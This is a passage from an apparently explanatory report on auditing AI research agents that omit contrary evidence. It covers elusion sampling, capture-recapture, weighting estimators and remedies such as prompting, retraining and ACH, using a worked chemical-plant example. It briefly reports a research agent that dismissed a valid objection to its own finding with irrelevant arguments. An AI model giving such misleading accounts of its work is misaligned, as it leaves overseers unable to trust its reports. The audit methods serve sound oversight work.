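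Modest labelling errors can hide a bias. Suppose the labeller confuses supporting and contrary documents 10% of the time, regardless of whether the report cites them. On average, plant K's ten contrary documents become twelve, and the report appears to cite two of them. The 30 supporting documents become 28, and the report appears to cite ten. The odds ratio falls from 5.2 to (10/18) / (2/10), or about 2.8, so the auditor needs many more reports to detect the bias.

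Errors that lean one way are worse, because pooling more reports does not remove them. If the labeller is the same model as the analyst, it may label a document neutral for the same reason that the analyst ignored it, and the count will miss the omission. Using a different model reduces this risk. A person should also relabel a random sample of the documents marked neutral, because omission rates exclude them.

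## Estimating the evidence the search never found

The audit of plant K's report started from the 40 relevant documents that the search retrieved, 30 supporting and 10 contrary. Contrary documents that the search missed, such as an inspection report that matched no query, appear in neither the log nor the report. The log would therefore list the same 10 contrary documents whether the file held 10 or 100.

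The auditor needs to know recall, the share of all relevant documents in the collection that the search retrieved. The log shows the number retrieved but not the total number of relevant documents. Researchers avoid this problem by using test collections in which someone has already labelled the relevant documents. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* uses BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 questions and a fixed set of 100,000 documents. An office has no such labels for its own file.

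An agent that runs many searches may still miss much of the relevant evidence. In tests on *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026), research agents did not consistently find more of it than one-pass RAG did. Their clearer advantage was in keeping irrelevant material out of the report. Human searchers are also poor judges of what they have missed. Blair and Maron had lawyers in a real case search until they felt sure they had 75% of the relevant documents. From a sample of the unretrieved documents, Blair and Maron estimated that the lawyers had found about 20%.

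### The elusion sample

In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents from its own files, and the other side cannot see what the search left behind. Lawyers therefore use an elusion sample, a random sample of the documents the search did not retrieve (the null set). The elusion rate is the share of the null set that is relevant.

In *City of Rockford, et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc., et al* (2018), a case about the price of a drug for infants with seizures, the two sides had agreed to search for documents by keyword. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois reasoned that any such search will miss an unknown number of relevant documents, and that a random sample of the null set (the documents the search did not return) can be used to estimate that number. The drug company objected to the expense of sampling but offered no evidence of what it would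 be, and the court found the sample reasonable.

Suppose the search for plant K retrieved only the 40 relevant documents, leaving 360 of the 400 unretrieved. The auditor draws 60 of these at random and gives them to a reader who has not seen the report. The reader finds 5 contrary documents, 1 supporting document and 54 with no bearing on the question. Each sampled document represents six unretrieved ones (360/60), so the auditor multiplies each count by six.

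| | Retrieved | Found in the sample | Estimated missed | Estimated total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 30 | 1 | 6 | 36 | 83% |
| Contrary | 10 | 5 | 30 | 40 | 25% |

The retrieved documents favoured the precursor hypothesis by three to one, but the full file was about evenly split. An auditor who checked only omission rates among the retrieved documents would have missed most of the problem.

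Five documents are too few for a precise estimate. The usual 95% interval for the number of missed contrary documents is roughly 10 to 66, so recall for contrary documents could be anywhere from 13% to 50%. For missed supporting documents, the interval is 1 to 32, so recall could be anywhere from 48% to 97%.

The sample is much better at showing that the search treated the two sides differently. If it had missed both at the same rate, a quarter of the missed relevant documents would be contrary, as among the retrieved ones. The chance that at least five of the six relevant documents in the sample would be contrary is then

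6 × (1/4)^5 × (3/4) + (1/4)^6 ≈ 0.005,

or about once in 200 samples. The auditor can be fairly confident that the search lost contrary documents more often, without knowing how many it lost.

### What a larger sample buys

The interval of 10 to 66 comes from a formula that treats the null set as infinite. That is harmless in a collection of millions, but here the reader has already read a sixth of the null set. Correcting for this narrows the interval to about 12 to 63. The next table uses the corrected method and assumes that contrary documents keep appearing at the same rate.

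| Documents read | Contrary documents found | 95% interval for the number missed | Recall for contrary documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 12 to 63 | 14% to 45% |
| 120 | 10 | 18 to 49 | 17% to 36% |
| 180 | 15 | 21 to 43 | 19% to 32% |
| 360 | 30 | exactly 30 | 25% |

Reading a second batch of 60 cuts the width of the interval from 51 documents to 31, and a third cuts it only to 22. Someone could read all 360 in a few days, which may be sensible for a file this small. Sampling saves far more work in a large collection, because the sample size needed for a given precision hardly depends on the size of the collection.

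A low elusion rate is easy to misread as high recall. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million documents, 100,000 of them relevant. A review selects 100,000 documents, of which 55,000 are relevant, and discards the other 900,000. The elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, is only 5%, but that is 45,000 documents, so recall is just 55%. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells document-review software, though the arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

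When relevant documents are rare, even a large sample leaves a wide interval for recall. In another of their examples, about 10,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant, and a sample of 1,500 from the discarded pile contains ten relevant ones. The elusion rate is only 0.67%, but recall could be anywhere from 41% to 83%. Contrary documents are likely to be rarer than relevant documents as a whole, so an auditor who wants a separate estimate for them will probably have to read more.

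A sample that contains no contrary documents doesn't prove that the search found them all. By the Rule of Three, if a sample of n documents from the null set contains no contrary ones, their share of the null set is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the 60 documents sampled from plant K's null set had included no contrary ones, up to 3/60 of the null set, or 18 documents, could still have been contrary. That is nearly twice as many as the search retrieved.

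Labelling mistakes matter more here than they did in the count of omissions, because nearly everything in the sample is irrelevant. A reader who wrongly calls 5% of irrelevant documents contrary will add about three false ones to the five real ones. Multiplied by six, these become 16 extra "missed" documents. A second person should therefore check every document the first reader marks as relevant, which takes little time because there are few of them.

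The count of retrieved documents can be wrong too. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, a professional association for electronic discovery, warns that using an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents reviewers have already labelled. If two of plant K's ten retrieved contrary documents turned out to be neutral, recall would be 8/38, or 21%.

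### A disputed elusion test

An American patent case shows how a tiny elusion rate can mislead both sides. In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, Favro (2023) had to settle the dispute as special master, an outside expert appointed by the court. Deal Genius had produced 54 emails from agreed searches. It then read a random sample of 2,397 documents from its null set of 590,706 and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The null set later grew to 662,502 documents, and Favro calculated that it would contain about 530 relevant ones at the same rate. The 95% interval is roughly 70 to 2,000.

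O2COOL proposed one more search term. It returned 28 documents, and Deal Genius judged all of them relevant. None had been in the sample, so Favro doubted the sample's reliability. That doubt seems misplaced, because a random sample of that size would miss all 28 about 89% of the time. The 0.08% figure misled people, but the sample also yielded an estimate of several hundred missed documents, which is alarming compared with a production of 54.

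Favro's remedy was still a good one. He ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search term, which added only 18 new documents, or 50 with their attachments. When relevant documents make up one in a thousand of a collection, random reading is a slow way to retrieve them, while a well-chosen query can find them at once. A random sample can also help an auditor choose that query. If three of the five contrary documents in plant K's sample use the word "effluent", which no earlier query contained, that word is a good candidate for the next query.

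People outside the organisation that holds the documents may be unable to get an elusion sample. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) describes a July 2026 ruling in a lawsuit against LinkedIn, which was using a generative AI tool to decide which documents were relevant. The plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates. The court refused because they cited only the number of documents under review, 204,444, and no specific deficiency. This reasoning is rather circular, since an elusion sample is one of the best ways to find one. An office that buys reports from an outside vendor would do better to put the right to a sample in the contract.

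### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture uses the number of documents that two searches both found to estimate how many they both missed, without anyone having to read the documents that neither search retrieved. Petersen devised the method in 1896 to count fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, according to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012). A biologist marks the fish in a first catch, releases them, and checks what share of a second catch is marked. Researchers have since applied the method to literature searches, and *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (2015) proposes it as a rule for deciding when to stop looking for papers.

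Suppose a second search of plant K's file, run with different queries, finds 24 contrary documents. Six of them are among the ten that the first search found. The second search has therefore found 6 of 10, or 60%, of a group of contrary documents that it did not choose. If it found 60% of all the contrary documents, and that came to 24, the file holds 24/0.6, or 40. In general,

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 10 × 24 / 6 = 40.

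Together the searches found 10 + 24 − 6, or 28 different documents, so they missed about 12.

This simple formula tends to be too low when the numbers are small. Webster and Kemp average over all the totals that could have produced the observed counts, and large totals pull the average up. For two searches that each try to find everything, their estimate is

missed = (A − both + 1) × (B − both + 1) / both = 5 × 19 / 6 ≈ 16,

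with a standard deviation of about 12. The estimate of the total rises from 40 to about 44, with a great deal of uncertainty. Most of that uncertainty comes from the overlap. With five shared documents instead of six, the simple formula would give 48, and with seven it would give 34.

A large overlap makes the method far more precise. In one medical review that Webster and Kemp examined, one author found 177 relevant papers, the other found 265, and 171 were on both lists. Together the lists contained 271 different papers, and Webster and Kemp estimated that both authors had missed about four others, with a standard deviation of 2.5.

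### When the two searches are not independent

The calculation assumes that a document found by one search is no more or less likely to be found by the other. The next table shows what happens when this assumption is false. The file actually holds 40 contrary documents, and the searches again find 10 and 24 of them.

| How the searches are related | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
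| They tend to find the same documents | 9 | 27 |
| They are independent | 6 | 40 |
| They tend to find different documents | 3 | 80 |

Two runs of the same AI analyst are likely to produce the error in the first row. They use the same model and search tool and word their queries similarly, so they tend to find the same documents easily. The auditor sees a large overlap and concludes that the search is nearly complete. The problem is worse when the second agent has read the first one's notes.

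The way searches are set up can also cause the opposite error. Some search tools hide documents that an earlier search returned, as Chen and colleagues' tool did when they collected training data. An office might also word one search around precursors and the other around pesticides. Each search then tends to find documents that the other misses, and the small overlap makes the file seem to contain much more contrary evidence than it does.

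A group of documents that neither search can find distorts the estimate most. Suppose plant K's file holds 80 contrary documents, of which 40 are typed and 40 are scanned pages that the search tool cannot read. The two searches work independently on the typed documents and return 10 and 24, with 6 in common. The estimate is 40, which is correct for the typed documents but half the true total, and an analyst cannot detect the shortfall from the counts. Webster and Kemp warn about such hidden groups, but add that even a lower bound is better than no estimate.

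It helps to make the second search as different as possible from the first, for example by having a person run it with another tool and without seeing the first results. The auditor can also compare the capture-recapture estimate with one from an elusion sample, in which scanned pages are as likely to be selected as typed ones. In the original plant K example, both methods give a total of 40. If the elusion sample had given 80 and capture-recapture 40, the likely reason would be a blind spot shared by both searches.

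With three or more searches, the auditor can use Chao's estimator, which *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies to document review. The simplest form squares the number of documents that exactly one search found and divides by twice the number that exactly two searches found. If 12 contrary documents turned up once and 6 turned up twice, the estimate is 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 missed documents. The reasoning is that when many documents turn up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. Statisticians treat the result as a lower bound when some documents are harder to find than others.

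### Weighting documents by their chance of being read

An auditor who knows how likely the analyst was to open each document can correct for the selection directly. The method is inverse-probability weighting, which divides each observation by the chance of making it. Suppose the analyst had a 50% chance of opening any given supporting document and a 10% chance of opening any given contrary one, and that it opened 18 supporting and 4 contrary documents:

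supporting: 18 / 0.5 = 36

contrary: 4 / 0.1 = 40.

The opened documents favour the precursor hypothesis by more than four to one, but the corrected totals are about even. The elusion sample is weighted the same way. Each document in the null set had a one-in-six chance of selection, so each sampled document counted as six.

The correction becomes unstable when the analyst has only a small chance of opening a document. A document with a 1% chance counts as 100 documents in a run that opens it and as zero in a run that doesn't. If the chance is zero, no weight can help, because the analyst would not open the document in any run.

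*Search Shapes Conclusions*, a paper from September 2026, bases an audit of research agents on this idea. The researchers first fix a candidate pool, the set of documents available for a question. Each document gets a score from −1, if it completely supports one side, to +1, if it completely supports the other. The target is the average score over the whole pool, which represents what the pool supports. A careless auditor would instead average the scores of only the documents the agent read.

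Plant K's file contains 36 relevant documents that are supporting, scored +1, and 40 that are contrary, scored −1, so the average score is −4/76, or about −0.05. The 40 retrieved documents, 30 supporting and 10 contrary, average (30 − 10)/40, or +0.5. This kind of average gives every document equal weight, however diagnostic it is, unless the auditor fixes weights beforehand.

### Two audit questions

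Auditors can easily confuse what the pool supports with how much the search policy (how the agent ranks, selects and stops) changed the evidence it read. No single estimate can measure both. Suppose the agent searches plant K's file twice, once with supporting documents ranked first and once with contrary documents first, and reads very different evidence each time. A good estimate of what the pool supports should still be about −0.05 both times, because the pool hasn't changed. The difference between the corrected estimates is then about zero, so it doesn't measure the ranking's large effect on what the agent read. To measure that effect, the operator has to run the search both ways and compare the uncorrected averages, much as the paired test compares two wordings of a question.

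For the question about the pool, the paper proposes an estimator called Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS). It begins with a cheap prediction of every document's score, made before the search from information such as the document's visible features. It then uses the documents that the agent read to correct the average prediction:

raw estimate = average prediction + (1/K) × sum of (actual score − predicted score) / (N × p × s).

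N is the number of documents in the pool, and K is the maximum number of rounds. The agent reads one document per round. The chance that the agent would choose a given document in a given round is p, and the chance that the search would last until that round is s. Both p and s come from the log.

For example, suppose an agent searches a pool of ten documents for one round, and the predicted scores average +0.2. The agent reads a document with a predicted score of +0.5 and finds it firmly contrary, with an actual score of −1, so the error is −1.5. The agent had a 20% chance of choosing this document, twice the 10% chance under random choice, so the error counts half. The raw estimate is 0.2 − 1.5/2, or −0.55.

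Averaged over many searches, the raw estimate equals the pool's true average even if the predictions are bad. This holds only if the logged chances are correct, every document has some chance of selection, and every round has some chance of taking place. A single short search can still give an estimate far from the true average, so CESS keeps only part of the correction. This step, called shrinkage, makes the estimates steadier but gives up the guarantee that they are right on average. With a factor of one half, the example becomes 0.2 − 0.375, or about −0.18.

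When the agent could never have selected some of the documents, the paper gives a range instead of a single figure. If 30% of the pool is out of reach and the rest averages +0.5, the pool's average lies between +0.05 (0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3), if every unreachable document is fully contrary, and +0.65 (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3), if every one is fully supporting. If half the pool is out of reach and the rest still averages +0.5, the range is −0.25 to +0.75, and the auditor can no longer tell which side the evidence favours.

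### How well the correction worked

The largest test of accuracy used 200 questions from medical reviews, with 3,169 studies in the candidate pools. Two open models each ran four rounds of search on every question under three document orders, for a total of 1,200 searches. The table shows the average error in estimating what the pool supports and how far the estimate moved when the document order was reversed. Lower values are better for both.

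| Method | Average error | Change when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 |
| Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0 |
| Raw correction, no shrinkage | 0.189 | 0.263 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 |

CESS had about 9% less error than the plain average and was 39% less sensitive to order. The raw correction was slightly worse than no correction, so shrinkage was essential with four documents per search.

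The second test used Open Deep Research, a public agent, on 36 debate claims. The researchers kept its planning and query writing but replaced its search tool with one that drew documents from a fixed pool with known probabilities. They ran 216 searches, in pairs that began with the same query but used opposite rankings. By the fourth round, 64% of the pairs were using different queries and 75% had read different documents, which shows that an initial ranking can change the later course of a search.

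Using the first two documents from each search, CESS reduced the average error from 0.573 to 0.229, the 60% improvement that the paper emphasises. But the predictions alone, without reading any documents, had an error of 0.240, so nearly all of the improvement came from having a prediction for every document in the pool, and very little from the weighting. CESS got the direction of the evidence wrong in 31% of cases, compared with 33% for the predictions alone and 49% for the plain average.

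Other results in the paper also suggest that an auditor with good predictions for the whole file may gain little by adding the weights. On longer searches of the same claims, CESS had an average error of 0.310. A much simpler method, which moved the plain average three-quarters of the way towards a typical value from other questions, had an error of 0.243. CESS was less sensitive to document order, but it got the direction wrong in 52% of cases, compared with 39% for the simpler method. The paper also compares CESS with simple shrinkage in 28 settings. At equal accuracy, CESS was less sensitive to order in 10 settings and no different in 18. At equal sensitivity, it was more accurate in 3 and less accurate in 10.

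To study search policy, the researchers ran 4,800 searches in which the agent either chose its own documents or had them chosen at random, and either decided when to stop or continued for ten rounds. The effect of the agent's choices on the evidence was fairly repeatable across three runs, at 0.68 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The effect of its stopping decisions was much less repeatable, at about 0.10, so three runs are too few to say much about stopping on any one question. Differences between CESS estimates correlated with the measured effect of the agent's choices at only 0.27 and 0.24. This supports the paper's argument that operators have to run the search both ways to know what a search policy does.

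### Using the method on a real file

Most search tools are not built for this audit because a document ranked below the cut-off has no chance of appearing for that query. The researchers simulated a search without random choice and found that the agent could reach only 3.6% of the pool on average. Their range contained the true answer in all 16,000 simulated cases, but it was almost uninformative because, with the rest of the pool out of reach, it covered about 96% of the scale.

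An operator who controls the search tool could give every document a chance of being retrieved. In plant K's case, the tool might make one selection in ten at random from all 400 documents and record the probabilities. A document that could appear only through these random selections would have a tenth of the chance it would have under fully random selection, so its prediction error would get ten times the weight. This method is workable but noisy, and the random selections amount to a small elusion sample spread through the search. For a single file, reading 60 unretrieved documents is simpler. The weighting makes more sense for an office that runs hundreds of searches and wants to monitor all of them.

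### Uncollected evidence and the open web

All three methods estimate only the evidence that the search missed within a collection, not the evidence that the collection itself lacks. If nobody ever sampled the waste water at plant K, the auditor could read all 400 documents, confirm that recall is 100%, and still not know what a sample would have shown. Before the Iraq war, collectors worked from instructions written on the assumption that the weapons existed, so even a perfect search of their reports would have returned the same slant. An auditor can list the observations that each hypothesis predicts and check whether anyone looked for them, but that requires knowledge of chemical plants, which no sample of the file can replace.

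Nobody has a list of the pages on the open web, so there is no null set from which to draw an elusion sample and no pool over which to average. *Search Shapes Conclusions* limits its guarantee to a specified pool for this reason. Capture-recapture can still produce an estimate from two search engines, but both favour popular pages and neither can reach private ones, so the estimate covers only pages that each had some chance of finding. It is also less reliable because pages appear and vanish between the two searches.

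The auditor can partly check for missed evidence by pooling the results of several searches. Several people and systems search the web with queries worded for both hypotheses. The auditor saves every page they return, then measures what share of the relevant pages the AI analyst found. If the pool holds 50 contrary pages and the analyst retrieved 15 of them, its recall of contrary pages is at most 30%, because any that everyone missed would lower it further.

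## Making the system look for evidence against its hypothesis

An operator who knows how much contrary evidence an AI analyst loses can try to make it search more thoroughly for that evidence. The cheapest remedy is a prompt instruction to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis. A second search that starts from the rival hypothesis adds to the cost of every report, and retraining takes data, computing time and access to the model's weights. Structured methods such as analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) are slow for people, though a model can fill in the tables. These remedies act on different parts of the work, so an office can easily pay for one that doesn't fix the actual fault in its system.

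### Telling the model to look for counterexamples

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2-4-6 and told them that the triple fit a hidden rule. They tried to discover the rule by proposing other triples, and the experimenter told them whether each one fit. People tended to guess something like "numbers that go up by two" and to propose triples such as 1-3-5 or 8-10-12. These always fit, because the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone with that guess can find out that it is wrong only by proposing a triple that doesn't go up by two, such as 1-2-3, and hearing that it fits. This is Klayman and Ha's case of a hypothesis narrower than the truth.

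Six of the 29 people got the rule right the first time they announced one, and 21 found it eventually. The six had proposed 1.79 triples that did not fit their current guess for every triple that did, compared with 0.24 for the other 23.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, had language models play a similar game. Each opening triple fitted four rules, so a model could not identify the right one without testing. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated a guess and proposed a triple, and the software reported whether the triple obeyed the hidden rule. Eleven models took part, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they played both with and without written reasoning. Each played 80 games under each prompt.

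Two of the prompts came from studies of people. The opposites prompt tells the model to pick one property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property, for example a falling sequence after a rising one. The two-rule prompt asks for two rules, one for "DAX" triples and one for "MED" triples, which are all the others. A triple that breaks the hidden rule then counts as an example of MED instead of a wrong answer.

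Jhaveri and colleagues report that the prompts raised discovery of the rule from 42% to 56% on average. Those figures match the average over both prompts for the six models that reasoned before answering. Across all eleven models, discovery rose from 32% to 41% with the opposites prompt and to 37% with the two-rule prompt. The five models without reasoning improved a little with the opposites prompt, but their discovery rate fell from 19% to 13% with the two-rule prompt.

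The Qwen3 models make it possible to separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the prompt. In the table, the number in brackets is the ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning on, opposites prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 6% (0.35) | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) |
| Qwen3 14B | 23% (0.72) | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% (0.50) | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) |

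Longer reasoning raised success in all three models, while the share of disconfirming tests fell. The models probably drew better conclusions from the answers they got, but they did not choose better tests. So an operator can't assume that a model will look for contrary evidence by itself just because it reasons at length.

The scoring was generous, since a game counted as a success if any of the 45 guesses was right, even if the model later abandoned it, whereas an AI analyst writes one report. Every test in the game also gets an answer, but a search for evidence against a hypothesis may return nothing useful. If the analyst responds to the instruction with a keyword search for "plant K not producing precursors", it will get much the same documents as before. It is probably safer to tell the analyst to list what the file should contain if plant K makes only pesticide ingredients, and to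 search for those things.

The evidence that such instructions help models with real search tools is mixed. Xiao and Yu's version helped four of the five models that a hint had misled but made the fifth less accurate. A model can also comply only superficially, by raising an objection without properly considering it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a DeepSeek V4 Pro agent that declared a hypothesis refuted because no method scored above 85% on data the agent had generated. In its discussion, the agent raised the right objection, that its data might be harder than real data. It then dismissed the objection with three arguments that did not address it, even though an easier version of its data had produced a score of 100%.

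### Training the habit into the model

A prompt has to be included every time, and a model can overlook it in a long set of instructions. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore tried to train models to behave this way without it. They had Qwen3 models play 1,600 games with the opposites prompt and recorded the 45 tests in each, which gave 72,000 examples. They then trained the same models to produce those tests when given only the ordinary instructions. In new games, the trained models did about as well without the prompt as the original models had with it.

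The training carried over to the Blicket test, which psychologists designed for children. A machine lights up when certain objects are on it, and the player has to work out which objects matter and whether one of them is enough to light it. The trained models did better than the originals, but an opposites prompt written for this test improved the originals more than the training did.

The effect of the training also carried over to mathematics, where the models had up to five more attempts after a wrong answer. The trained 8B model eventually solved 60% of the problems from AIME 2025, a difficult school competition, compared with 33% for the original model. On a harder set, it solved 40% compared with 30%. The 32B model's gains were 7 and 2 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. In these trials, software alerted the model to each wrong answer, but an AI analyst gets no such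 alert when its first reading of a file is wrong. The result is therefore better evidence that the training helps a model change course than that it helps a model notice when it needs to.

Retraining could also teach a model to rely too heavily on disconfirming tests. The hidden rules in these games were mostly broad, which makes such tests more useful. Klayman and Ha's argument favours positive tests when the property in question is rare, so a model that always looked for disconfirming evidence could waste searches. Before paying for retraining, an office would want to see gains on document search, which Jhaveri and colleagues did not test. It would also have to repeat the retraining whenever it replaced the model.

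### Changing the model's internal processing

Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, intervene while the model is answering, without changing its weights. They start with pairs of prompts that differ in slant, such as a request for evidence supporting the view that the flavouring MSG is harmful and a request for evidence challenging it. The model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. Averaging the differences between the paired prompts' activations gives a direction v that roughly corresponds to the slant.

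MoLaCE then adds a multiple of that direction at a middle layer of the model:

new activations = old activations + α × v,

with α running from −3 to 3. Each value of α gives a slightly different version of the model, with its own probabilities for the next word. MoLaCE averages these probabilities, giving more weight to some versions than others according to how closely the user's prompt lines up with v. It mixes several values because no single one worked for most questions. Some prompts needed a strong push and others needed none.

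The best measure of its effect here is the share of questions that a model answers correctly under all three wordings: neutral, slanted one way and slanted the other. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, MMLU contains exam questions and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions.

| Model | TruthfulQA, before and after | MMLU, before and after | BoolQ, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
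| Phi-3 Mini | 21%, 23% | 34%, 54% | 36%, 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 30%, 59% | 43%, 49% | 56%, 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4%, 23% | 59%, 50% | 63%, 69% |

Eight of the nine figures rose, some by a lot, and the ninth, Llama's on MMLU, fell by 9 points. Accuracy on neutral questions usually rose too (from 64% to 74% for Mistral on TruthfulQA), so part of the improvement is unrelated to slant. Kim and Torr also had copies of each model debate the answer. On TruthfulQA, this made the models less consistent across wordings, probably because the copies share the same lean and reinforce it.

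All three models are small and old, and they answered from memory. MoLaCE might help an AI analyst that discounts documents because of how the office worded its question. But it cannot supply a document that the search missed, and it needs access to the model's activations, which vendors of closed models do not provide.

### A second search from the rival hypothesis

Searching separately for each hypothesis deals with the loss of documents more directly. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that about 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp, a set of questions that need long web searches, went wrong while the agent was still choosing a direction. Agents did best when their queries named specific candidates and also moved between candidates. The success rate was 25% when queries were specific but rarely changed direction, and 26% when they changed direction often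 but stayed vague.

HypoSearch proposes up to five hypotheses and gives each its own search with a limited budget. The searches don't share findings, so an early find in one cannot crowd out the rest. Each search uses its hypothesis as a starting point rather than a claim to prove, and returns a summary of supporting evidence, contradictions and open questions. A final step compares the summaries and either produces an answer or starts another round with refined hypotheses.

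The fair baseline is five ordinary searches with their answers combined, because that also involves more searching. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a small subset of BrowseComp.

| Model | One search | Five searches, majority vote | Five searches, most confident answer | HypoSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.3 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 46.7 | 56.7 | 58.3 | 60.0 |
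| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 63.3 |

Most of the improvement came from searching more. The scores are all consistent with a set of 60 questions, and if that is the size, HypoSearch's lead over the better alternative is one question for each model. It also led on the other three question sets, usually by a few points at most, so the advantage looks real but small. The clearer benefit is that HypoSearch needs fewer tool calls than the majority vote. With Kimi, it made about 133 per question compared with about 205, though 133 is still roughly three times as many as one search makes.

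*FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides the work differently. One agent proposes candidate answers, and separate agents try to refute them, each starting without the first agent's history. A refuting agent returns a verdict (reject, survive or uncertain), the evidence it found, the requirements the candidate fails and suggestions for further searches. The proposing agent drops rejected candidates and turns the open points into new queries. Dou and colleagues also train the models with rewards for useful steps, including those that refute an unsupported hypothesis. They report better results on five sets of search tasks.

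For an intelligence file, searching from the rival hypothesis seems better than using a refuting agent. A refuting agent attacks what someone has proposed, so if the analyst never proposes that plant K makes only pesticide ingredients, nobody builds the case for it. The agent's verdicts suit questions where one failed requirement, such as an author's wrong birth year, settles the matter. But the clean waste water at plant K has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, which should lower the odds of the hypothesis without eliminating it.

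For plant K, the operator would start a fresh agent without the first one's notes and ask it what the file should contain if the plant makes only pesticide ingredients, and whether the file contains it. The operator would then merge the two sets of documents, remove duplicates and have the model weigh them in answer to the neutral question. The second search has to test the serious alternative to the first hypothesis. A search for signs that plant K is an empty shell would find nothing and make the first hypothesis look stronger. Counting the documents each search returned would also be a mistake, because two searches with equal budgets may return equal numbers even if the file contains much more evidence for one hypothesis.

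### An ACH matrix for plant K

ACH compares hypotheses in a table, with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows. The analyst rates how well each item fits each hypothesis, removes rows that do not help distinguish the hypotheses, and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Finally, the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items and lists future observations that would change it. Here is a short matrix for plant K, with the likelihood ratios used earlier added in the last column.

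| Evidence | Makes precursors | Makes only pesticide ingredients | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded fence | Consistent | Consistent | About 1 |
| Large order for a dual-use chemical | Consistent | Inconsistent | 2 |
| Shipment to an odd address | Consistent | Inconsistent | 2 |
| Email about secrecy | Consistent | Inconsistent | 2 |
| Clean waste-water sample | Very inconsistent | Consistent | 1/3 |
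| Inspection report on the pesticide line | Very inconsistent | Consistent | 1/3 |

The analyst first discards the fence, because its row is the same in both columns. Of the remaining items, two count against precursors and three against pesticides alone, so a simple count favours precursors. If "very inconsistent" counts double, the totals become four against precursors and three against pesticides alone, which favours pesticides alone. The likelihood ratios give odds of 8 to 9, or 47%. If the analyst decides that an order for a dual-use chemical is consistent with making pesticides, the simple count is tied at two each, and the weighted count favours pesticides alone more clearly, with four against precursors and two against pesticides alone.

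The matrix also leaves out how common precursor plants are, so it looks the same whether they are common or rare. If only one plant in 20 of this kind makes precursors, the prior odds are 1 to 19, and the same evidence gives posterior odds of 1/19 × 8/9, or a probability of about 4%.

The method's main strength is that it makes the analyst ask how likely each item of evidence would be if the other hypothesis were true. Gogleva and colleagues' models failed at this step. An AI analyst should therefore fill the cells with estimated probabilities instead of "consistent" and "inconsistent". The software can then multiply the ratios of these probabilities and combine the result with the prior, as long as someone has merged documents that share a source.

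### Trials of ACH with people

Later trials give little support to the claim in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* that the method (ACH) is proven. One of the first serious tests was *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, a MITRE study by Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) that appeared again in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author. Twenty-four employees of a research corporation, half of them with experience as intelligence analysts, assessed three explanations for the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS *Iowa*. They read 60 items of evidence in four rounds. Half the participants learned ACH from a tutorial and filled in a matrix as they went.

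Nobody knows for certain what caused the explosion, so the trial could not measure accuracy. Cheikes and colleagues instead measured bias, as the correlation between a person's confidence in a hypothesis after one round and how strongly they rated the next round's evidence as supporting it. Without bias, the correlation should be near zero. It was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People rarely mistook evidence against a hypothesis for evidence in its favour, or the reverse (14 of 984 ratings), but they gave more weight to evidence that favoured their own hypothesis.

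The effect of ACH depended heavily on experience. Among people who had never worked as analysts, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among those who had, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference that could again be due to chance. The experienced analysts showed little bias even without ACH, so there was little for it to reduce. But these groups had five or seven people each, and the statistical test treated several correlations from the same few people as independent, so even the large effect among novices needs to be replicated.

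A 2019 experiment tested the version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) that the Cabinet Office taught British intelligence staff, using a scenario adapted from the reporting on Iraq's weapons. ACH had no significant effect on how many participants showed confirmation bias, or on how many gave undue weight to evidence because of the order in which it appeared. However, the sample was small enough that the experiment had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could easily have missed one. The possibility that a source was lying influenced judgements of credibility most.

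Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, gave 50 analysts from a British intelligence organisation a task with a correct answer. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each tribe. By Bayes' theorem, the most probable tribe had a 46% chance of being his. Half the analysts had half a day's training in ACH and were told to use it, and the others worked as they liked. Some totals in the table are smaller because not everyone's notes allowed a judgement.

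| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
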